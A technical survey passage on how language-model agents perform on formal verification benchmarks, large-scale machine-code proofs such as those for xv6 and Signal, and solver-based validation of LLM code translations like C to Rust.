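In Lean, acceptance rates rose sharply once models could work as agents. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark's BigNum, VerifiedCogen and Verina sets. The original procedure gave each model five attempts, and Yao ran it with reasoning switched off. In the agent version, the model could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts in the conversation and search Lean's mathematics library for lemmas. Each search or submission counted toward a limit on model calls.

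| Model | Original procedure | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 14.2% | 24.6% |

On BigNum, the hardest set, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 tasks after 20 calls. It solved another 22 in the next ten calls and reached 54 tasks after 50 calls. Stopping at 20 calls would have made most of these tasks look too hard for the model.

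CLEVER shows a similar jump. Its 161 tasks, adapted from HumanEval, originally required a model to write a Lean specification from a description, prove it equivalent to a human-written reference, write the program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all four steps for one task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the tasks to three coding agents, with one session per step:

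| Agent | Program proved against the reference, all 161 tasks | Program proved, 78 sound tasks | All four steps, 161 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 (92.3%) | 56 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 (89.7%) | 55 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 (67.9%) | 35 |

The "all four steps" column counts a task if either of two attempts at the specification succeeded. Claude reached 59 with a further prompt that asked for several possible specifications.

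The 78 sound tasks are those with no known flaw that affects this step. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. Some were impossible to satisfy, and others were too weak. GPT-5.4 proved programs correct against 33 flawed specifications. Flaws elsewhere in the benchmark made four tasks impossible, including two that depended on number theory conjectures that were then open.

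Bad specifications also account for part of the older 8.1% rate in the vericoding benchmark's HumanEval row for Lean, which uses the CLEVER tasks. But the nine models together solved only about 13 of those 161 tasks, far fewer than the 72 sound tasks that GPT-5.4 solved alone.

### What explains the rise?

Bursuc and colleagues report that success on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. In this older benchmark of 782 Dafny programs, the model only has to restore missing proof annotations. The 68% comes from one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96% counts tasks solved by any of several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, so the rise between single models is 21 percentage points. In 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and their repair system, AxDafny.

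Better models explain part of this. Tan, who worked on the rerun, kept the original prompts and success criteria but updated the software around the models, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Faria and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because every model got the same programs, prompts and number of attempts. With ten attempts and feedback, success ranged from 34.5% for GPT-4 to 96.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

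Yao's results show that the procedure can matter as much as the model. Under the original procedure, GPT-5.4's success rate on the 423 tasks was only 2.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5's. That comparison may understate the newer model's progress, because Yao switched reasoning off and Bursuc and colleagues don't state which reasoning setting they used. The agent version more than doubled GPT-5.4's success rate with ten calls. More checks can't explain this gain, because tasks that used all ten calls averaged only about 3.5 submissions, fewer than the five allowed before. But reasoning, the continuing conversation and the library search all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The rise on CLEVER is even harder to attribute, because the models, tools and time limits all changed.

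Another possible explanation is *contamination*, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions in training. Faria and colleagues tested for it by including GPT-4, whose training data ends before the programs' source collections appeared. In five independent attempts, GPT-4 solved 29.1% of the programs and GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved 36.4%. They interpret this result as a sign of low contamination, but the evidence is weak because the comparison does not include Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model. They also found no significant difference between the ten programs they newly wrote and the rest, but ten programs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

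Fan and colleagues wrote 45 new C functions for the VeriFast study. With the fullest contracts, each of the three models solved more than 60% of these, compared with 36% to 44% of the complete set. Most of the complete set was already public, so contamination would normally make the new functions harder for the models, not easier. However, the new functions needed much shorter proofs, and Fan and colleagues had used them to choose the prompt and the models.

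Contamination is also unlikely to explain the gains in Yao's experiment, where the same model attempted the same tasks under both procedures. If GPT-5.4 had memorised the proofs, it should have solved more than 24.6% of the tasks under the original procedure, although reasoning might have helped it recall some of them. The sharp late improvement on BigNum looks more like gradual problem-solving than recall.

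## How far does verification reach into large programs?

A program with thousands of functions is far too large for a single solver query. In *modular verification*, a deductive verifier keeps the queries small by checking each function separately, using the contracts of the functions it calls. But somebody has to write the contracts and lemmas, and their number grows with the program.

### One function at a time

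Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, give an example simplified from the memory-management code of a verified operating system. The version below has shorter names. It takes the number of bits in a physical memory address and returns the largest possible address:

```rust
fn max_address(bits: u64) -> (top: u64)
    requires 32 <= bits <= 52,
    ensures top < 0x10_0000_0000_0000,
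{
    assert((1u64 << bits) > 1) by(bit_vector)
        requires 32 <= bits <= 52;
    assert((1u64 << bits) <= 0x10_0000_0000_0000)
        by(bit_vector)
        requires 32 <= bits <= 52;
    (1u64 << bits) - 1
}
```

The expression `1u64 << bits` is 2 to the power of `bits`, and the long hexadecimal number is 2⁵². The two `assert` lines have Verus prove, by reasoning about bits, that the power is greater than 1 and at most 2⁵². The first fact shows that the subtraction can't go below zero, and the second implies the postcondition.

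When another function calls `max_address(48)`, Verus checks that 48 lies between 32 and 52, then assumes that the result is less than 2⁵² without examining the body again. A program with twice as many functions of similar difficulty therefore needs about twice as much solver time. A programmer can also rewrite the body without affecting the callers' proofs, as long as the contract stays the same.

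However, the caller can't prove that the result is exactly 2⁴⁸ − 1, because the contract doesn't include that fact. If the caller needs it, somebody must strengthen the postcondition and prove that the function satisfies the new version. Rules about the whole system add more of this work. If no two processes may share a page of memory, for example, every function that assigns pages needs a contract stating that it preserves the rule.

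Large systems also make individual queries harder, since a contract can refer to definitions from many other files. Functions in Yang and colleagues' collection depend on an average of 498 lines of specification, compared with averages of between 8 and 25 lines in three earlier sets of small Verus tasks.

### 849 proofs from real systems

VeruSAGE-Bench contains 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of computers. Each task is one function or lemma whose original proof needed annotations. Yang and colleagues put it in a single file with every definition it depends on, removed all proofs, and set Verus to assume the contracts of the other functions. The model had to supply the missing proof.

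The study compared two kinds of agent. The "hands-off" agent is an ordinary coding assistant with a short prompt, access to Verus and its standard library, and a tool that detects forbidden changes. This agent decides when to stop. The "hands-on" agent has a planner that picks one of more than 16 specialised helpers at each step, such as one for induction or one for bit arithmetic. It stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

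| Model | Hands-on success | Hands-off success | Hands-off time per task | Hands-off cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 17% | 3.3 minutes | $0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 45% | 25% | – | about $0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 50% | 3.7 minutes | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% | 9.2 minutes | $6.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 81% | 7.2 minutes | $5.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 94% | 15.3 minutes | $13.65 |

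The detailed guidance helped the weaker models, which made many syntax errors, but it held back the two Sonnet models. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 took ten small steps with the hands-on agent and found the proof only after the 20-minute limit. With the hands-off agent, it rewrote the whole proof and finished in two and a half minutes. The newest models may do better, since all of these date from 2025 except Qwen3.5, an open model from 2026.

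Opus 4.5's 94% is far above the Verus results for single functions in the previous section, such as GPT-5.5's 14% when it added proofs to competition solutions, but the tasks differ. System code has few loops, and loop invariants make up less than 2% of the human proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench, compared with 64% in one of the earlier Verus benchmarks. The agent could also run Verus any number of times. Under the same conditions, Sonnet 4.5 did worse on system code than on small tasks, proving 81% of the system tasks and 92% of 74 small tasks based on HumanEval.

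Memorised proofs probably don't explain the high success rates. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that was not yet public when Yang and colleagues began their experiments.

The original developers used helper lemmas in 460 of the 849 proofs. The standard tasks include the statements of these lemmas, which show how an expert divided the problem. When Yang and colleagues removed the statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on the same 460 tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. Without the statements, Opus 4.5 averaged 31 minutes and $52 per task.

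The effect depended heavily on the project:

| Project | Tasks | Lines of specification per task | Opus 4.5 success | Cost per task | Success without lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil logic library | 104 | 29 | 100% | $1.86 | 100% |
| Vest, a parser library | 22 | 29 | 100% | $1.88 | 100% |
| Node Replication | 29 | 41 | 100% | $2.21 | 100% |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 51 | 94% | $5.53 | 100% |
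| IronKV, a key-value store | 118 | 141 | 96% | $9.78 | 97% |
| Persistent storage | 63 | 249 | 97% | $9.12 | 93% |
| NRKernel, memory management | 204 | 676 | 91% | $22.30 | 84% |
| Atmosphere | 157 | 731 | 93% | $15.60 | 96% |
| Anvil Kubernetes controller | 63 | 2,037 | 83% | $32.87 | 41% |

The last column covers only the tasks whose human proofs used lemmas, so some of its figures are higher than the overall success rates. Cost rises with the amount of specification, even though each task requires a proof of only one function. On the Kubernetes controller, 58 of the 63 tasks used lemmas, and removing the lemmas halved the success rate and tripled the cost to $96.

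Many of the controller's proofs depend on invariants of the whole system, which the experts had to strengthen until every step preserved them. Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on the controller to this.

### What the tasks leave out

In VeruSAGE-Bench, people had already written the code and contracts and found a proof, so each task was known to be possible. During development, by contrast, a proof may fail because the code or the contract is wrong.

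A small experiment with Atmosphere comes closer to that situation. Atmosphere's developers hadn't finished some of their proofs, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 33 of them. One unfinished lemma stated that removing the first element of a non-empty list leaves a list that doesn't contain that element. After several failed attempts, the model gave [1, 1] as a counterexample and proposed adding the condition that the list has no duplicates. It suggested corrections to five lemmas in the same file, and the experts confirmed all five.

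People had written most of the proof for 17 of the unfinished functions. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these proofs when given their work, but only six without it.

Extracting each task into its own file also saves the model from searching a large project for the relevant definitions. Sonnet 4.5 could prove two Atmosphere functions in single files, but in the full project of more than 150 files it finished only one. It used up its token allowance on the other after an hour and more than $40.

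A system has a complete proof only when every function has one, because each proof assumes the contracts of the others. A success rate of 94% per function can therefore leave far fewer than 94% of systems fully verified. Opus 4.5 proved all the tasks in only three of the nine groups. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a project-wide goal into the right contracts while fixing bugs in the code.

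### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about much larger pieces of existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

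A fuzz test is a short function that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. A typical one looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data,
                           size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer chooses `data` and `size`. The theorem replaces these individual choices with "for all":

for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when it runs on d.

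According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share. A bounded checker would also struggle, because it might need more than 60 million copies of a loop that reads the input one byte at a time.

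Starting from fuzz tests avoids the need to write a new specification for each library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the project converted the tests into formal specifications automatically. But the property is weak, because a library could return the wrong answer for every document and still satisfy it. The theorem also covers only code that the fuzz test can reach, so a library function that no test calls remains unchecked.

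The proofs are very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

A no-crash theorem is false if the program has a crashing bug, so a failed proof can lead to a repair. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The bugs included logic errors and memory errors such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

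The project also included two proofs of a different kind. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, which is much stronger than proving that it doesn't crash. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and verified it with Verus. The interpreter is the project's main example of generated code, whereas people wrote the 123 libraries.

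### The processor in the theorem

Anthropic's proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and assume a mathematical model of the processor and of the parts of Linux that the programs use. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, where the compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs don't cover their binaries. Those users still benefit from bug fixes in the source code.

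*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much the choice of platform matters. Anthropic's programs used musl, a small C standard library, while most Linux systems use the more complex glibc. Musl's string-comparison function compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches. The glibc version that ran on Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its developers optimised it heavily for speed.

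Before reaching `main`, a simple glibc program on x86 also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as a musl program on RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 still used Lean to prove a security property of a complete x86 program, from start to exit. They had started the project only in mid-September 2026.

Their theorem has many conditions. For example, it assumes that the program runs on one specific processor model and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before `main` begins. The proof covers only a single-threaded program that contains its own copy of glibc, whereas most Linux programs load a shared copy when they start.

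### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind announced a similar result in November 2026. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents verified a small compiled program that uses Signal's library, libsignal, to set up sessions and send messages between two people. Covering compiled code matters because a secure messaging protocol can still fail if the program that implements it has a bug. The proof doesn't cover the whole app or other parts of libsignal. EconoTimes puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines, roughly twice DeepMind's headline figure, perhaps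 because the two counts include different files.

The result covers less software than Anthropic's but establishes stronger properties. Fuzz tests supply only a no-crash property, which a program that sent every message unencrypted could satisfy. For Signal, the agents proved security properties that the DeepMind team had specified (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security*, 2026). The guarantee therefore depends on whether the team chose the right properties and stated them correctly. DeepMind has published the proof files, so other researchers can check this.

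### An operating system from start to finish

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel from MIT. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It runs on several processor cores at once and must keep its files consistent if the power fails. Zeldovich is also a co-author of Anthropic's report, so the two projects aren't independent.

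Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem describes what a user sees on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, they had to cover the kernel, the user programs involved, and every order in which the cores, disk and other devices might act.

The proof is modular too. It uses separation logic, extended to cover devices as well as memory. Proofs about individual instructions support proofs about functions, which support a theorem about the whole kernel. The proofs about user programs rely on the kernel's guarantees, so they don't have to cover its code again. Modular verification therefore isn't specific to tools with SMT solvers, and even an explicit proof of a system this small needs it.

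The work took 102 days, including developing the underlying framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Experts spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof of seL4, an earlier verified kernel, though the two proofs cover different properties. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. They had to fix these bugs and make a few other small changes, but xv6 was not originally designed for verification. By contrast, developers had planned to verify the Verus projects in VeruSAGE-Bench.

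Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and were heavily involved in choosing the intermediate specifications. Their prompts to Claude contained about three times as much text as the paper. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that secrets can't leak from one process to another.

### Proving a copy of the program

Another way to handle a large program is to prove facts about a copy of it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work.

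So far, 4,071 functions have passed this review, which Andrews and Zhang put at 16% of CPython. The work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the theorems apply to the Lean copy, so if the copy differs from the C code on an input that the tests missed, a theorem can be correct while the C function is wrong. The Rocq proofs of xv6 avoid this problem because they start from the bytes the processor runs, though they still depend on a model of the processor.

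### Short proofs and long proofs

Proofs for a solver-based verifier are much shorter than proofs in Rocq because the solver works out the remaining steps each time the verifier runs. In the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 solved with the hands-off agent, it added an average of 44 lines per function, while the human experts added 17. The Rocq proof of xv6 has about 240 lines for every line of kernel code, although that count also includes the framework and the user programs.

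The difference in length comes from the kind of code being verified as well as from the solver. The Verus proofs are about Rust source code, while the Rocq and Lean proofs about xv6, Signal and the 123 libraries have to track processor instructions, registers and memory addresses. Claude's Rocq proof for one compiler stage, which doesn't involve machine code, needed only a few thousand lines.

The solver has to complete a short proof again on every run, so timeouts and solver instability remain a risk that grows with the number of queries.

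A failed query can also give the model little information for its next attempt. On one task from the Kubernetes controller, Opus 4.5 cost more than $500 to run before it gave up, writing that the "SMT solver is not able to connect the facts". Lean and Rocq instead show what remains to be proved after each step, so the model can see where its proof is stuck.

Once an explicit proof is complete, the same version of the checker will accept it again without searching for a proof. This makes checking more predictable, but checking a proof of several million lines still isn't quick. Explicit proofs may also be harder to maintain. A Verus user who changes one function has to recheck its callers only if its contract changes. But recompiling a program can change instructions and addresses throughout the binary, so a proof about machine code may need many repairs even after a small edit. Models could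 make those repairs, but none of these projects shows how much work that would take over years of development.

With a proof about machine code, users don't have to trust the compiler. The proof also covers supporting code that a proof about source code may leave out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified Lean implementation of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it didn't cover the runtime.

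Users of explicit proofs still have to trust the proof checker and the model of the machine, and both can contain errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official RISC-V model that their proof relied on. They corrected it, but an undetected mistake in such a model could undermine every theorem that uses the model.

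### Who wrote the code

Most of these projects apply model-written proofs to code that people wrote:

| Code | Author of the code | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Rust systems in VeruSAGE-Bench | People | Several models, checked by Verus |
| 123 open-source libraries | People, with fixes by Claude | Claude, checked by Rocq |
| Signal's encryption library | People | AlphaProof Code, checked by Lean |
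| xv6 | People | Claude, checked by Rocq |
| CPython | People, with a Lean copy by Claude | Claude, checked by Lean |
| Interpreter for part of Python | Claude | Claude, checked by Verus |

The results show that models can now prove important properties of substantial programs, but they are only indirect evidence about programs that models write themselves. A model writing new code can choose a structure that makes the proof easier, an option that did not exist for the 123 libraries. But a new system has no existing contracts, lemmas or fuzz tests, so the model or its user has to decide what each part must guarantee. People contributed most to the xv6 proof by making these decisions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), drawing on their work at the verification company Runtime Verification, similarly argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs take less effort, the main difficulty is moving to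 specifications and models of the system.

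## Can the original program serve as the specification?

When a language model translates or optimises existing code, the old program already states what the new one must do. Nobody has to write a postcondition, because a solver can search for an input on which the two programs differ:

there is an x such that old(x) ≠ new(x).

If no such x exists, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample.

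### Two small optimisations

Suppose a model replaces `x * 2` with a left shift by one place. For 32-bit words, the query is:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (not (= (bvmul x #x00000002)
                (bvshl x #x00000001))))
(check-sat)
```

The answer is "unsat". Both operations drop the top bit, move the other bits up one place and put a 0 at the bottom.

Now suppose the model also replaces `x / 2`, for signed x, with an arithmetic right shift, which moves every bit down one place and copies the sign bit into the gap. The assertion becomes:

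```
(assert (not (= (bvsdiv x #x00000002)
                (bvashr x #x00000001))))
```

This time the solver returns "sat", with a counterexample such as x = `#xffffffff`, which is −1. Division in C rounds towards zero, so −1 / 2 is 0, but the shift rounds down and gives −1. The results differ for all negative odd numbers, a quarter of all 32-bit values, but tests that use only positive numbers would miss the difference.

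The model can repair the code by adding 1 to negative numbers before the shift. If no caller passes a negative number, the plain shift is also correct, but the solver then needs the precondition x ≥ 0, which the expression `x / 2` doesn't include.

### Refinement instead of equality

Equality is too strict when the old program has *undefined behaviour*, meaning it performs an operation for which the language allows any outcome. In C, the signed product `x * 2` is undefined if the result doesn't fit. If the new program instead uses a shift that drops the top bit, it gives −2,147,483,648 at x = 2³⁰, which is acceptable because C allows any result there.

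Validators therefore usually check *refinement*, which requires every behaviour of the new program to be one that the old program allows:

for every input x, behaviours(new, x) ⊆ behaviours(old, x).

Refinement works in only one direction. Replacing the shift with a signed multiplication would be wrong, because the old program has a definite result at x = 2³⁰ and the new one could do anything.

*Translation validation* applies this check to each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct in advance. It suits language models because they follow no fixed procedure that anyone could verify, as Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) point out in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*.

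The best-known validator for compiler code is Alive2. It compares two versions of a function in LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for C, Rust and other languages use. Alive2 encodes both versions, including their undefined behaviour, in a query for the solver Z3. Some operations in LLVM IR can delay undefined behaviour. For example, an overflow in an addition marked as non-wrapping produces a value called *poison*, which causes undefined behaviour only when the program needs a concrete value, such as to choose a branch.

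Alive2 unrolls loops only to a fixed depth. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) lists two further limits. A result for 32-bit numbers doesn't carry over to other widths, and large functions overload the solver because Alive2 checks each function as a whole and bit-blasts it.

### Matching two loops

A tool needs an invariant about a loop's variables to verify that loop. To compare two loops, it also has to determine which points in the two executions correspond and how the loops' variables are related at those points.

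Suppose the old loop adds the elements of an array one at a time to a total s. The new loop processes eight elements per iteration and keeps eight partial sums, t₀ to t₇. After k iterations of the new loop, the matching point in the old one is after 8k iterations, where

s = t₀ + t₁ + … + t₇ (modulo 2³²).

After k iterations each, the old loop would have read only an eighth as many elements as the new one, so comparing them at that point would not reveal such a relation. If the array's length isn't a multiple of eight, the new program also needs extra code to handle the remaining elements.

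This kind of optimisation is called *vectorization*. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write up to 100 vectorized versions of each of 149 loops from a standard compiler benchmark. They compared these versions with the original loops on random inputs, then used Alive2 on the 125 loops for which at least one version passed.

Alive2 alone left 82 of these undecided, often because it ran out of time or memory. Taneja and colleagues then simplified the queries. They assumed that the number of iterations was a multiple of the vector width, typically eight, so they could write out eight copies of the original loop's body without testing after each copy whether the loop had ended. For a few loops whose iterations don't depend on each other, they also checked each array position separately.

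| Check | Programs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 alone | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Old loop written out first | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Array positions checked separately | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Total | 149 | 57 | 61 | 31 |

Simpler queries settled 51 of the 82 undecided programs. The solver also refuted 37 of the 125 programs that had passed the random tests. In one of these, the original loop reads an element of array c only if the matching element of b is zero or negative. The new loop always reads eight elements of c, which can cause undefined behaviour that the original loop avoids.

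The 38% of programs proved correct is weak evidence about models newer than GPT-4. The proofs compare only one iteration of the new loop with the matching iterations of the old one, and they assume that different arrays don't overlap in memory. The second assumption is needed even for a loop as simple as `a[i] = b[i] + 1`. If `b[1]` and `a[0]` are the same memory cell, each iteration of the old loop after the first uses the result of the previous one, and the vectorized loop gives a different answer.

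### Bounded checks from C to Rust

Translating C into Rust is attractive because Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 2 to translate short C++, C and Go programs, mostly solutions to programming competition problems. It also compiled each original to WebAssembly, a low-level format, and converted that mechanically into Rust. The result is almost unreadable, but it serves as a reference in the same language as the model's translation. *VERT* then compared the two Rust programs using random tests and the bounded checker Kani.

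With a limit of 120 seconds per check, 585 translations passed the bounded check: 233 of 569 from C++, 193 of 520 from C, and 159 from Go. Only 43 also passed with unwinding assertions on, so most of the passes were established only up to the bound. VERT counts both timeouts and counterexamples as failures, so there are no separate figures for refuted and undecided programs.

The 585 passes may be even weaker evidence than that. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined VERT's published files and found that none of its 90 recorded bounded passes had reached the assertion that compares the two programs. In the defective translations that passed, the harness ran the model's translation on the fixed value 12 but allowed only 0 or 1 for the reference program. No execution could reach the comparison, so Kani reported no errors.

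One of the accepted translations is of a C function that computes hexagonal numbers. The C function returns n(2n − 1), which is 15 for n = 3, but the Rust version adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n², or 9. Hassnain tested 305 of VERT's translations and found errors in 48. According to VERT's records, all 48 had passed the random tests, and 21 had also passed the bounded check.

Other systems have the same problem as VERT. Hassnain tested translations from 11 systems, counting a difference between a C program and its translation only on inputs where the C program had no undefined behaviour. The released translations from all 11 systems included defective ones, 86 of which had passed the systems' own checks. For 81 of those 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that reveals the error. A basic safeguard is to plant known bugs in a translation and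 see whether the check catches them, but Hassnain found such a test reported for only one of the 34 systems surveyed.

### Proofs for every iteration

Unrolling was the main obstacle to full verification in VERT. For five functions that had timed out, Yang, Takashima and colleagues tried the deductive verifier Verus, writing the specifications and invariants by hand. They verified three, but one 15-line function needed 92 lines of specification and proof.

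Language models can write the invariants too. In *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 translated short programs into specialised languages for large data sets, network switches and tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions). One Java loop adds up the numbers below 100 in a list. The model replaces it with two operations, one that turns every other number into 0 and one that adds up the result. It also proposes an invariant:

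0 ≤ i ≤ n and sum = new(first i elements),

where new is the translated program. When the loop ends, i = n, so the old program's result equals the new program's result on the whole list. A solver checks the invariant in the same way as for a Dafny loop.

Bhatia and colleagues' system, LLMLift, solved 137 of 138 tasks:

| Target | Solved by LLMLift | Solved by an earlier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, for large data sets | 44 of 45 | 40 |
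| Network switches | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| TACO, for tensors | 60 of 60 | 57 |
| Other tensor operations | 23 of 23 | 23 |

The high success rate partly reflects the choice of tasks, since earlier tools without a language model had already solved 130 of them. The ten network programs contain no loops, so they needed no invariants. For the others, the target languages have operations that closely match the loops, so the invariants follow a simple pattern. If none of the invariants for a translation works, LLMLift treats the translation as wrong, although a better invariant might have proved it correct.

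Kim and colleagues went further in 2026 with R2C2, which uses language-model agents to write refinement proofs in Rocq. They used GPT-6 Sol to translate the 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark into Rust, then GPT-6.1 Sol to write the proofs. They also ran VERT and *RustAssure* (2025), a symbolic execution tool, on the same translations.

| Tool | Proved or passed | Difference reported | No result |
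|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2, every iteration | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT, bounded | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure, bounded | 147 | 74 | 298 |

One example program checks a list for duplicates by sorting it and comparing neighbours. The C loop uses an index i, while the Rust loop moves a window of two elements along the list. The proof relates the loops through two conditions, that both programs hold the same sorted list and that the window starts at position i − 1. Each iteration then compares the same two elements, so either both loops stop with the same answer or both continue. Because C and Rust store the list differently in memory, the proof represents both layouts as the same abstract list.

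R2C2 took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 per program on average. The slowest case, with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours. But extra time alone doesn't explain R2C2's advantage, because RustAssure had up to three hours for each function and still gave no result for more than half.

VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and Kim and colleagues found that none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had used invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. Another 32 arose because VERT required equality instead of refinement, for example when the C program had undefined behaviour and the Rust program stopped with an error. In the remaining 23, VERT had changed the code's behaviour while preparing it.

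R2C2 also gives false alarms, and only three of its 26 counterexamples were genuine. One involves a C program that stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C program processes three characters. The Rust program also stores 3, but then tries to process the whole string and crashes. In the other two, the Rust program crashes when memory allocation fails, whereas the C program receives a null pointer. The 23 false alarms arose because R2C2 compares compiled code. The C programs had undefined behaviour, mostly from signed overflow, which the compiler had turned into instructions with a definite result. R2C2 then required the Rust program to match that result.

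The 519 programs in the benchmark average only 13 lines. R2C2 failed on seven of them because of unsupported language features, not timeouts. It also validated translations of the reading and writing functions of a 312-line image-compression library, which took 12.6 and 7.0 hours respectively.

### Bugs and assumptions in the original

A translation proved equivalent to the original program has the same bugs. A faithful translation of `Abs`, the absolute-value function from the first section, still returns a negative number for −2,147,483,648. If the model fixes this bug, the solver reports a counterexample, just as it would if the model had introduced a new one.

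*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) handles both cases when translating eBPF programs from C to Rust. These are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Heimdall explores all paths through the compiled versions of the C program and its Rust translation, then uses Z3 to check whether their return values, stored data or emitted events can differ. If they can, it uses a language model to judge which program is at fault. It sends faulty translations back for repair and reports suspected bugs in the C program to the developer.

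Using Claude Opus 4.6, Heimdall translated 109 of 115 programs and proved the translations equivalent to the originals under stated conditions. It partly proved equivalence for three more, and the other three exceeded the limits of the symbolic execution or the solver. The kernel accepts only programs with bounded execution, which avoids much of the difficulty with loops. Feedback from the checks made a large difference. On a subset of 51 programs, Opus 4.6 produced 11 equivalent translations as an ordinary coding agent and 50 with Heimdall. However, some of the ordinary agent's failures came from storing the same data in a different place.

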